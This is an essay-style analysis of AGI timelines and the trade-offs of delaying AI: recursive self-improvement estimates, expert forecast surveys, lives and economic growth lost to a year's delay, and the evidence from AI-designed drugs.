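Here r is the return to research, meaning how fast algorithms improve relative to how fast research effort grows. The term u is the proportional gain in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and c is how strongly that index responds to better algorithms.

They set r at 1 because research effort and the efficiency of algorithms have both roughly tripled each year. This means that ideas have been getting harder to find, with each doubling of efficiency taking twice the effort of the last. They estimate c at 6.5, so doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. The loop sustains itself only if those 4.5 points double research effort, which requires a gain of about 15% per point.

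The actual figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and over that period Anthropic's staff went from no clear benefit to a reported fourfold gain in productivity. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded. The authors conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining but is getting stronger.

This rough calculation could be wrong in either direction. The fourfold figure is probably too high, and a twofold gain would give only about 4% per point. But the authors also list an estimate that algorithms become ten times as efficient each year, rather than three times. That would lower the threshold to between 7% and 8%, which the loop would already have passed if the fourfold figure is right. The return per point is also an average, so it could miss a recent change. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, the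 current return would be about 19% per point, well above the threshold.

The observed speed of AI progress doesn't show whether AI self-improvement can sustain itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) combines the strength of the feedback and the rate at which further progress gets harder into a number like the reproduction number of an epidemic. Above 1, each improvement is more than enough to produce the next. The number can pass 1 before anyone notices an acceleration, just as an outbreak can spread unseen. Progress can also be rapid while the number is below 1, because companies are adding people and chips.

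In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which describes the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic reported that it had found no sustained twofold acceleration in its progress. METR's November assessment superseded that finding, estimating that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its earlier pace. But a one-off doubling is still compatible with a feedback loop too weak to sustain itself.

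The loop could also run strongly for a while and then stall, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. For instance, no AI can more than double the speed of a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity. AI research might also accelerate only on problems with clear scores, such as coding and mathematics, without much improvement in the vaguer skills that most of the economy needs.

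Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) provide the best direct evidence about those vaguer skills in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and separate credits for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions and rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

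The agents did all the engineering without help, and their initial ideas resembled those of the human authors. They then tested them on small or artificial datasets and treated weak negative results as findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and left more than half of their budget for model use unspent. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that human reviewers later found, but the agents usually added caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. A second run on one of the questions, using GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, failed in similar ways.

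Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach, and AI companies have since released stronger models. The experiment is also consistent with a fast loop, because a company whose agents do all the engineering may still move much faster even if people choose the ideas. But it does count against the claim that mid-2026 models could already replace those people.

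### Forecasts and their definitions

Surveys of experts give later dates than the AI companies do, but they ask about different things. Since 2016, the research group AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences and in leading journals. It published its latest round in September 2026, using answers that 1,580 researchers gave in December 2024, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records of predicting events). At the early end of the range, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's forecast for a "superhuman AI researcher", the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than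 its AI ones.

| Who answered | When | Milestone | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts: 1,580 researchers | December 2024 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
| AI Impacts: same survey | December 2024 | Machines could take over every occupation | 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute: experts | April–May 2026 | AGI, as defined below | 2050 |
| Forecasting Research Institute: superforecasters | April–May 2026 | AGI, as defined below | 2047 |
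| Forecasting Research Institute: experts | April–May 2026 | 80% success on eight-hour software tasks | 2030 |
| Forecasting Research Institute: superforecasters | April–May 2026 | 80% success on eight-hour software tasks | 2028 |
| Cybernews: 103 researchers | October 2026 | AI matches a well-trained person on a wide range of intellectual tasks | 2029–2031 (calculated from the answers) |
| AI Futures Project: the update's authors | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |

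Survey forecasts depend heavily on how the question is worded. In the AI Impacts survey, the dates given for AI doing every task and for AI doing every occupation are 56 years apart, although a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job. The survey's authors can't fully explain the gap. The question about tasks, as worded in AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), included the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption", and the word "occupation" may have made respondents picture real workplaces. A survey whose answer can shift by half a century is poor evidence for any particular year. The response rate was also only 10%, and the sample probably included too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to.

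The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI is particularly demanding. The system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The date therefore depends on whichever occupation is hardest to automate. The forecast is also for when most panellists will agree that such a system exists, and they could take years to agree. The 2050 median assumes that this happens before 2100, which the median expert considers 80% likely. Without that assumption, the median would fall in the late 2050s.

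So one person could consistently expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and the panel's AGI much later. But definitions don't explain the whole gap, because the two groups also disagree about the facts. The panel's median expert didn't expect AI to manage eight-hour software tasks at 80% success until 2030, and an AI that could replace a company's whole research staff would surely have to manage those. Opinions also differ widely within the panel. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in its forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

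### The forecasters' record

Experts have mostly underestimated how quickly AI would progress on benchmarks. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022, 89 superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and 80 experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025 (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). The panel described by Murphy and colleagues gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. If the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Mowshowitz reports holds up, AI did this within about a year of the forecast, since the hypothesis is one of those problems.

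The panel's forecasts of the time horizon became outdated even faster. In spring 2026, the median expert expected the best 80% horizon to rise from 1.5 hours when the survey opened to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR had already measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for Mythos Preview. If the horizon had doubled every four months from there, it would have passed eight hours before the end of 2026 rather than in 2030.

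Forecasters may also be underestimating how much AI will speed up its own development. In a pilot study by METR (2025) with eight experts and ten superforecasters, the median expert gave a 20% chance of a threefold acceleration in effective computing power by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. METR's estimate for Anthropic in late 2026 was about twofold, but it measured capabilities at one company, so it isn't directly comparable to the threefold figure.

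Forecasters have sometimes expected AGI too early. Kokotajlo's median date for AGI was 2027 in early 2024, 2028 in February 2025 and the end of 2029 by that August. In December, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had, largely because the group now expected less help from AI before that point. In 2026 the dates moved earlier again. Kokotajlo's median for automated coding went from late 2029 to mid-2028 in April, and in November the *Q3.5 Timelines Update* gave a unanimous forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed development. Repeated changes show that a forecaster responds to evidence, but swings of several years within twelve months also suggest that the model behind the dates is fragile.

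In the AI Impacts surveys, the median forecast for machines doing every task has moved earlier each time, from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024.

Forecasters who expect AGI later have a record of underestimating what AI can do, while those who expect it soon have sometimes overestimated the effects of those capabilities. Both records make sense if AI improves fastest at tasks with clear scores, since someone could then correctly predict that AI would beat a series of benchmarks and still expect AGI too soon. Neither group's forecasts of AGI itself have been tested yet. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, takes a position between the two and puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

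### What the date changes

Extra time for safety research is more valuable if AGI will arrive soon. A one-year delay increases the time available by half if AGI is two years away, but by only about 4% if it is 24 years away. Assuming researchers make the most important discoveries first, the extra year would reduce the danger far more in the first case, so a short timeline tends to raise Δp, the fall in the probability of catastrophe from a one-year delay.

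If AGI arrives early, more people now alive could also benefit from it. Someone with five years to live could benefit from AGI that arrives in 2028, but might die before it arrives if it is delayed by a few years. AGI that arrives in 2050 would come too late for that person under any policy. Other people would still die because of a one-year delay in 2050, but perhaps fewer than from the same delay in 2028, because ordinary medicine would have had two more decades to find treatments.

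The reason AGI might come late also affects which policies and research would help. If the limit is power and chips, public money for data centres could bring AGI forward, and safety research on today's language models would probably stay useful. If LeCun is right that AGI needs an idea nobody has had yet, more data centres would do little to hasten it, and much of today's safety research might concern the wrong kind of system. In that case, a pause in training large language models would do little to delay cures, but it would also do little to improve safety.

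People can plan for AGI without assuming it will arrive in a particular year. Mowshowitz argues that a plan is bad if it needs the crucial events to happen after 2027, or if it fails when they take longer. A government that gave AGI a 30% chance of arriving within three years would have reason to prepare now, while still funding the medical research that people will need if AGI doesn't come.

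## How many lives would a year of delay cost?

Estimates of how many people die every day range from 150,000 to 170,000. Bostrom uses the upper figure, which is about 62 million a year. Most of these people die of age-related or other medical problems. If advanced AI could one day prevent a large share of these deaths, some people would die because of a year's delay. How many depends on what AI medicine would eventually achieve and whether anything else would achieve it first.

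The journalist Kelsey Piper made the argument in *The costs of caution* (2023), replying to a Twitter user who had asked supporters of a moratorium to think of terminally ill people, who can't wait. Piper uses the lower figure of 150,000 deaths a day, and adds that five million families a year bury a child under five. Medicine has tens of thousands of top researchers, she writes, and every field has useful problems that nobody is working on. If AI could do a researcher's work, there might be hundreds of millions of AI researchers, each better than the best humans. She concludes that someone who expected a cure for cancer in 2200 should think there's a good chance of one within years of such AI arriving.

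Piper still wants AI development to go a lot slower. Her grandparents are in their nineties, and she thinks faster AI may be their best chance of living beyond the next few years, but she considers the risk of an irreversible catastrophe too high. She accepts that delay would do terrible harm but rejects premise 4, that the added safety isn't worth it.

### The arithmetic of a year's delay

Suppose AI-driven medicine eventually prevents half of present deaths, or 31 million a year, and that it reaches that level through steady progress over ten years. If AGI arrives a year late, about 3.1 million more people die in each of those ten years, or 31 million in all. If the progress takes thirty years instead, the delay causes only about one million extra deaths a year, but over three times as many years, so the total is again 31 million.

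The total doesn't depend on the shape of the build-up. Let D be the number of deaths a year, a(t) the share that medicine prevents t years after AGI arrives, and A the share it finally reaches. A one-year delay then costs

D × ∫ [a(t) − a(t − 1)] dt = D × A.

Moving the whole curve one year to the right removes one year at its final level. The speed of the build-up changes only when the deaths occur:

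| Years until AI medicine reaches its full effect | Extra deaths within ten years of AGI's original date | Extra deaths in total |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 million | 31 million |
| 10 | 29 million | 31 million |
| 20 | 15 million | 31 million |
| 30 | 10 million | 31 million |

Slow trials and slow distribution don't by themselves reduce the number of lives lost to a delay. That number depends much more on the share of deaths AI medicine could eventually prevent. A year's delay would lose about 6 million lives if that share were 10%, and about 56 million if it were 90%.

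This calculation assumes that nobody uses the extra year to shorten the build-up. Suppose governments spent it simplifying trials and training people to run them, and the build-up then took eight years instead of ten. The average cure would arrive four years after AGI rather than five, which would exactly make up for the delay. But this counts in favour of delay only if governments could not have done the same work without it.

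The calculation also covers only the cures that AGI would reach first. If ordinary medicine or narrower AI would cure the diseases behind a fifth of the preventable deaths before AGI could, a year's delay would cause about 25 million deaths instead of 31 million. A rival cure that comes decades after AGI's doesn't change the figure, because it comes too late for the people who died during the extra year. Slow trials do matter here, because other researchers have much more time to find a cure first if AGI would take thirty years after its arrival to deliver it instead of three.

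Bostrom gives an extreme example. Suppose people became confident that, even without AGI, the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years. Waiting 50 years for AGI would then carry about the same risk of death as waiting nine and a half years does now (five years at the full death rate plus 45 at a tenth of it). He doesn't expect systems just short of AGI to bring such a fall quickly, because trials and distribution are slow. If the death rate changes sharply when those systems appear, he thinks it is more likely to rise, since they could help people make biological weapons or provoke a major war.

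Averting a death only postpones it. A person cured of heart disease at 75 may die of cancer at 80. Among adults, the risk of dying doubles with roughly every eight years of age, so halving it at every age would give a 70-year-old the risk of a 62-year-old and add at most about eight years to a life. The yearly number of deaths would then rise again as the postponed deaths occurred. The loss from a delay is therefore best counted in years of life, and 31 million deaths could mean very different numbers of years lost.

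The five million children who die before the age of five each year account for about 8% of all deaths. But if each of them gained 70 years, that would be 350 million years of life, more than if 31 million old people gained ten years each. Many of these children die of diseases that doctors already know how to prevent or treat, so money and clinics would help them more than new discoveries.

### Why Amodei expects cures quickly

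In his 2024 essay, Amodei predicts that powerful AI will compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. The AI he imagines does everything a biologist does, including inventing new methods and directing people or robots to run experiments. He argues that most progress in biology comes from very few discoveries, perhaps one a year, such as CRISPR gene editing and mRNA vaccines. He thinks such discoveries could come at least ten times as often if there were many more talented researchers.

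He has several reasons for thinking that talent is what's missing. The same few people often make these discoveries, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many discoveries could also have come years sooner. Biologists knew about CRISPR in bacteria from the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. And most discoveries don't depend on one another, so AI could pursue many at once.

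The tenfold figure also depends on Amodei's view that nearly everything else in biology follows from these big discoveries, which he estimates drive more than half of the field's progress. If they drove half of it and came ten times as often, while the other half continued at its old pace, biology would move 5.5 times as fast, and ten years would bring 55 years of progress rather than 100. Amodei's view is plausible for laboratory techniques, because other laboratories can copy them, but less plausible for medicines, because each has to go through its own trials.

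He forecasts that medicine will prevent or treat nearly all natural infections, and that cancer cases and deaths may fall by 95% or more. He notes that cancer death rates have been dropping by about 2% a year for decades. At that rate, they would fall by 87% in a century and take almost 150 years to fall by 95%. He expects medicine to prevent Alzheimer's disease, but warns that existing damage may be very hard to reverse.

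Amodei accepts that intelligence can't remove every obstacle. Cells and animals grow at their own speed, biological data are often poor, and some experiments can't begin until others have finished. He is very sceptical that AI could deliver a century of progress in a single year. A commenter on *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a LessWrong discussion of the essay, thinks Amodei is too cautious because he appears to assume that AI will stay near the level of the best humans for years after reaching it. Amodei had already answered this in a footnote, saying that he expects AI to keep improving but thinks each further gain in intelligence will help less.

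The more common complaint is that he isn't cautious enough. In *Levers for Biological Progress*, McCarty argues that biology doesn't yet have the data a superintelligence would need. Biologists can't tell whether a plant gene will make a working protein in a bacterium until they try it. Getting a new piece of DNA into cells can take a week, and human cells divide only about once a day. He also quotes Sam Rodriques, the head of the research organization FutureHouse. Rodriques's laboratory took six months to discover that a chemical leaching from a rubber gasket was ruining one of its projects. To find the problem, a robot would have had to notice an oily film in a dish without being told to look for it. McCarty agrees that AI will speed up biology, but thinks it needs faster and cheaper experiments to do so.

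### From a target to an approved drug

A new drug typically takes 10 to 15 years to develop, according to *Anthropic unveils Claude for Life Sciences* (Buntz, 2025). Researchers first choose a target, usually a protein involved in the disease. They then look for a molecule that acts on it and test that molecule in cells and animals. Phase 1 mainly tests whether the drug is safe in a small group of people, often healthy volunteers. Phase 2 tests whether it seems to work in patients, and at what dose. Phase 3 compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in a much larger group. The company then applies to a regulator for approval.

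In the table, the time from target to candidate comes from *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop*. The other figures are averages that the American trade group BIO published in 2021, based on drug programmes from 2011 to 2020.

| Step | Typical time | Drugs that go on to the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Target to candidate drug | 3–5 years | – |
| Phase 1 | 2.3 years | 52% |
| Phase 2 | 3.6 years | 29% |
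| Phase 3 | 3.3 years | 58% |
| Regulator's review | 1.3 years | 91% |

Multiplying the percentages gives an approval rate of about 8% for drugs that enter phase 1, or roughly one in 13.

AI has most clearly shortened the first step, finding a candidate. But even if that step took no time, a 14.5-year process would still take 10.5 years if the later steps stayed the same. Faster paperwork also helps a little. Buntz reports that the drug company Novo Nordisk used Claude to cut the preparation of clinical study documents from more than ten weeks to ten minutes. Saving ten weeks in each of the three phases would bring a drug to patients about seven months sooner.

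AI could achieve more by picking drugs that work. Phase 2 eliminates the largest share of candidates, often because the target matters less in patients than it did in animals. If the phase 2 success rate rose from 29% to 60%, companies would need about six candidates for each approved drug instead of 13. Each successful drug would take as long as before, but researchers would have to start again less often. So far the evidence for such an improvement is thin. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) found that 80–90% of AI-discovered molecules passed phase 1, well above the average, but only about 40% passed phase 2, and the phase 2 sample was too small to distinguish that from the usual rate.

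More effective drugs could also have shorter trials. Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, and statistics support him up to a point. If patients' results vary with a standard deviation of σ, and the drug improves the average by δ, a trial needs roughly

16 × (σ/δ)²

patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the benefit. A benefit of a fifth of a standard deviation requires 400 patients in each group, while a benefit of one full standard deviation requires only 16.

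A powerful drug can still have rare side effects. If a side effect affects one patient in 1,000, about 3,000 people must take the drug to give a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. Some benefits also take a long time to appear. Amodei points out that regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID in nine months, and thinks they could have done it in about two. But COVID was spreading fast, so the trials could compare infections among vaccinated and unvaccinated people within months. In a trial of a drug to prevent Alzheimer's disease, researchers have to wait to see who develops it. AI could shorten that wait if it found an early sign that reliably predicted the disease, but researchers would first have to show that the sign was reliable.

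### What AI-designed drugs have shown so far

Rentosertib is the best test of AI's contribution from the start of drug development, because AI helped choose the target as well as design the molecule. Insilico Medicine developed it for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, an often fatal disease that scars the lungs. The company's software picked the protein TNIK as the target and then generated molecules to block it. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* puts the time from target to drug candidate at roughly 18 months and describes a phase 1 trial in 78 healthy volunteers.

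*A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reported the phase 2a results. The trial enrolled 71 patients at 22 sites in China, according to BiopharmaTrend's *AI-designed TNIK inhibitor shows lung function gains in IPF* (2025). Patients received a placebo or one of three doses for 12 weeks, and neither they nor their doctors knew which. The main measure of benefit was forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a deep breath. It rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 on placebo. A change of about 80 millilitres is large enough to matter to a patient.

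That result is encouraging, but each group had only about 18 people, so chance could explain a good part of the difference. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* reports that the results for quality of life were "largely inconclusive", although coughing improved on the highest dose. The side effects that most often led patients to stop treatment were liver problems and diarrhoea. Twelve weeks is also short for a disease that progresses over years. Oldham describes a trial of nerandomilast, another drug for the same disease, that measured lung capacity after 52 weeks.

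*A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* mentions another phase 2a trial of rentosertib, with 60 patients in the United States. Across the industry, drugs entering phase 2 have about a 15% chance of approval, and those entering phase 3 have about a 52% chance. Rentosertib is somewhere between the two. AI probably saved a few years at the start of the drug's development, but it hasn't yet removed the need for any of the later trials.

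Another drug, zasocitinib, has got much further. It is a daily pill for psoriasis, a skin disease, and BioSpace's *Takeda’s AI-designed pill bests BMS’ Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial* describes it as "designed with AI". In two phase 3 trials, Takeda (2026) found that about 70% of patients had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11–13% on placebo and 30–32% on an older pill, apremilast. Serious adverse events were also more frequent, at 3.0% compared with less than 1% on placebo. In another phase 3 trial, more than 35% of patients had completely clear skin after 16 weeks, over two and a half times the rate on Sotyktu, a rival pill. The US regulator has accepted for review an application based on data from nearly 3,000 patients, and Takeda expects a decision in the first quarter of 2027.

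Approval of zasocitinib would be a milestone. When the rentosertib results came out in 2025, Insilico's own account, *AI Meets IPF*, acknowledged that no drug from AI-powered discovery had yet made it through clinical testing. But AI didn't have to find zasocitinib's target. Fierce Biotech's *Takeda clears path to FDA with phase 3 data* (2026) notes that Sotyktu, which is already on sale, works on the same protein. Psoriasis also kills few people. The trials are good evidence that AI can help design an effective molecule for a known target, but they provide little evidence of how soon AI could reduce deaths.

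General-purpose AI models can now do some of this design work too. eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* (2026) reports that Claude models designed small proteins that attached to 14 of 15 chosen targets. The result comes from Anthropic itself, and attaching to a target is only an early step towards a drug.

### The disputed enzyme discovery

In September 2026, Anthropic announced a discovery that seemed to fit Amodei's idea that important tools are hidden in data biologists already have. The company had about 950 Claude agents search a database of DNA sequences for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that the agents found more than 200,000 genes for these enzymes in 21 hours and chose 20 to examine more closely. One agent noticed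 that, in viruses that infect bacteria, the gene for one of the enzymes was next to short repeating pieces of DNA, an arrangement that resembles CRISPR. Anthropic said the same search would take an expert weeks or months.

Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had been studying the same system for four years. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that he had also shared unpublished drafts about it with Claude. Anthropic replied that it doesn't train Claude on users' conversations and that it knew of no published description of the system. According to NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?*, Anthropic also acknowledges that earlier research had identified the enzyme. It claims only to have recognized the repeating pattern beside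 it.

Mestre told CNN that he can't show Anthropic took his work (carried by Scripps News as *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*). He thinks it more plausible that the search relied on more human direction and existing knowledge than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests. Several of the scientists who ran the search are senior molecular biologists. The public evidence isn't enough to determine how much of the discovery was Claude's own.

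The number of lives lost to a delay depends more on the work that follows the discovery than on who made it. Mestre first came across these enzymes in 2022, and scientists still don't know what the system does. Nobody has shown that it can edit genes. Even if Claude's agents found the pattern entirely on their own, they saved weeks or months at the start of work that may take many years. People still carry out Anthropic's laboratory experiments, and Yuval Elani of Imperial College London told CNN that robots aren't close to doing the fiddly, one-off tasks that a good student does almost by instinct.

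### Curing diseases and slowing ageing

None of these results concerns ageing, and the largest promised gains depend on stopping it. Bostrom's main models assume a life expectancy of about 1,400 years after AGI, which would require medicine to keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. He also considers a case in which medicine doesn't stop ageing and AGI adds only 20 years.

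Amodei predicts that human lifespan could double to about 150 years, which he says would continue the trend of the twentieth century, when life expectancy rose from about 40 to about 75. As he acknowledges, that earlier gain came mostly from preventing premature deaths, especially in childhood. A child who survives measles and lives to 80 raises the average without ageing any more slowly, so the trend is poor evidence that anyone can reach 150.

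Amodei's biological evidence is more relevant. He says that some drugs extend the maximum lifespan of rats by 25–50% with few ill effects, and that some turtles live for 200 years. This suggests that no general law of biology fixes the human limit where it is now, but it doesn't show that a drug could raise that limit in people, who already live far longer than rats. Amodei hopes medicine might eventually add more than a year to life expectancy every year, so that most people now alive could live as long as they liked, though he says there is no guarantee that this is biologically possible.

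Testing a drug to slow ageing would be harder than testing one for almost any disease, since a trial that waited for people to live longer could take decades. Amodei thinks the most important need may be a biomarker, a measurement such as a blood test that shows how fast someone is ageing. But a drug might improve the measurement without slowing ageing. To rule that out, researchers would have to follow treated people long enough to see whether they lived longer, which is the wait the biomarker was meant to avoid. AI might find a good biomarker in data from people already followed for decades, but that data couldn't rule out the problem for a new drug, because those people didn't take it.

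It also matters whether a treatment slows ageing or reverses it. Suppose a drug halved the speed of ageing from the day a person started it. A 30-year-old would reach 140 before facing the risk of death that an 85-year-old faces today. An 85-year-old would have the risk of a 90-year-old at 95, and would probably gain only a year or two of life. Most of the people who would die during a year's delay are old or already seriously ill, so slower ageing would help them least. Only a treatment that made old bodies young again could give them the very long lives that the strongest versions of the argument depend on.

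## How much economic growth would delay forgo?

Advanced AI might also make people much richer, in which case a delay would mean forgoing income as well as cures. *AI and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) notes that US growth has stayed at roughly 2% a year for 150 years. Some models of AI predict almost no change in that rate, while others predict a rise to 30% or more. They differ mainly in how much human work they assume AI can replace, and how soon.

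### The cost of a late start

Suppose AGI raised growth from 2% to 10% a year as soon as it arrived. An economy that produces 100 today would produce 110 a year from now. If AGI arrived a year late, the economy would produce only 102 and would start growing at 10% from that lower level. Output would stay 7.3% lower than it would have been without the delay, and consumption would too if people kept spending the same share of their income. In 30 years, the economy would be 16.2 times its present size instead of 17.4 times.

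The economy still grows by 2% during the delay, so it reaches each level of income about nine and a half months late rather than a full year late.

The same method works if growth speeds up gradually. Let g be the growth rate that the economy would have reached by a given date without the delay. If everything happens one year later, and the economy grows by 2% in the meantime, consumption at that date is lower by a share of

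1 − 1.02 / (1 + g).

The loss therefore lasts only as long as the fast growth does. If AGI brought twenty years of 10% growth and growth then returned to 2%, the delayed economy would finish its twenty fast years one year later and catch up completely. People would have lost income in the meantime, but later generations would be no poorer.

### More workers and more ideas

A rich economy can invest in more machines, but it can't increase its number of human workers the same way. If AI systems could do people's work, companies could spend part of their output on AI workers, which would produce more output to spend on still more AI workers. If some of them did research, their discoveries would also make the others more productive.

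Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, work out how fast an economy like this could grow. They start with a standard model in which output is

Y = A × K^β.

Here K is the stock of machines, including AI workers, and A is the level of technology. If β is 1, twice as many machines produce twice as much. Twice the output also pays for twice the research. An estimate from US data implies that this eventually improves technology by only about 25%, because ideas get harder to find. Doubling the machines therefore multiplies output by 2.5. The economy can then add machines even faster, so growth keeps accelerating. Growth would accelerate even if β were somewhat lower, as long as doubling the machines alone raised output by more than about 60%.

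Growth could also be very fast without any new ideas, if AI workers were cheap enough. In Erdil and Besiroglu's calculation, growth exceeds 30% a year, which they call explosive, if an AI worker costs less than

$150,000 × s^(10/7),

where s is the share of output that the economy invests. They estimate the cost at $15,000, using chip prices of the time and a guess that the human brain performs 10^15 operations a second. At that cost, investing 20% of output would be just enough. If the brain performs ten times as many operations, an AI worker would cost $150,000 and the economy would have to invest everything it produced. Growth of 10% is much easier to reach. With 20% of output invested, the same reasoning allows a cost of about $72,000 per AI worker, although it ignores the need to replace old chips, which matters more at lower growth rates.

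These costs include computing and electricity but not robots. An AI system that could work only at a computer would not replace a nurse or a plumber, however cheap it was. Erdil and Besiroglu think widespread automation is about as likely as not to bring explosive growth by the end of the century. They warn against putting much confidence in that estimate, because it applies economic models far outside the conditions in which anyone has tested them.

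Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) models investment in more detail. Investment buys computing power, which automates more tasks and so raises output, and part of the extra output pays for more computing power. The model also includes constraints that slow this growth, such as the rising cost of building chip factories and data centres quickly. Even so, its default scenario had the world economy growing by 23% in 2027, according to Empiricrafting's *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*.

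Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE* acknowledges that some of the model's predictions are unrealistic. With the default settings, the world immediately puts 20% of its output, nearly $20 trillion a year, into AI development. One reason is that the model lets AI without a body replace people at every task. Another is that a single planner makes all the investments, and in the basic version knows in advance how well they will pay off. Real investors don't know this, and many would wait for proof. But growth would be faster if the model included the help AI might give to other technologies. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* recommends the model for qualitative lessons rather than precise forecasts.

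### Why growth might speed up only slowly

The economist Daron Acemoglu expects far less. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, he multiplies the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects by the average saving on each. For instance, if AI cut costs by 13% on tasks that make up 5% of the economy, productivity would rise by 0.65%. Acemoglu's own estimate is at most 0.66% over ten years. He expects GDP to rise by somewhat more, between 1.1% and 1.6% over the decade, according to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*

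Acemoglu takes both the share of tasks and the savings from studies of existing AI, so his method can forecast the effects of better office software but can't reveal much about AI that does nearly all intellectual work, including research. His result also depends heavily on which studies he uses. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, note that the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his choices and estimated about 0.7 percentage points a year, roughly ten times his estimate.

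Jones and Tonetti themselves allow for much more powerful AI and still expect growth to speed up slowly. Their reason is that production has weak links, meaning necessary tasks that hold up everything else, much as Amdahl's law describes for research. Suppose AI could do tasks that account for a share s of the economy in unlimited amounts, while output from all other tasks stayed the same. Total output would be multiplied by

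(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is close to zero, extra output from one task is almost useless without more of the others. When σ reaches one, unlimited output from a single task makes total output unlimited.

Software makes up about 2% of the US economy, so with σ at 0.5, unlimited free software would raise output by only about 2%. Jones and Tonetti also consider the effect of unlimited cognitive work, assuming that cognitive work makes up a third of the economy. With σ at 0.3, the value they prefer, output would rise by 18%. With σ at 0.5 it would rise by 50%, and with σ at 0.75 it would more than triple.

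The 18% figure is small partly because it excludes any other work that the people AI replaces might do. If they and their equipment could all move to the remaining tasks and do them equally well, the total gain would be nearly 80%. Few accountants could quickly become electricians, so the real gain would probably lie in between. Erdil and Besiroglu assume that everyone moves, which is one reason they calculate a hundredfold rise in output from automating 90% of tasks, even with σ at 0.5.

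Jones and Tonetti then simulate an economy in which automation speeds up research and research speeds up automation. If machines keep improving at the rate they have across American business, growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. The model produces this impossible result because it contains no physical limits. The faster simulation starts with growth of 4.2% in 2020, about twice the usual US rate, so the real economy is already behind it.

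The rates of improvement in both simulations rest on weak data. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT when businesses automated each task, a step they call "heroic". They estimate that machines in American business have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers. If ChatGPT overstated the rate of automation by a factor of two, that minimum falls to 0.1 points.

Other critics think Jones and Tonetti assume that weak links will be automated too slowly. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040 because it expects automation to come earlier than they do. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes most of the disagreement to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks. AGI would remove many bottlenecks, but it is defined by its ability to do intellectual work, and Jones and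 Tonetti's examples of lasting weak links include tasks that require physical work, such as rewiring a building and helping a confused patient through the night. Laws could preserve others by requiring a human judge or doctor. If AGI arrived in 2028 and capable robots only in 2040, delaying AGI by a year might forgo little growth at first, but it could forgo much more later if AGI was needed to design the robots.

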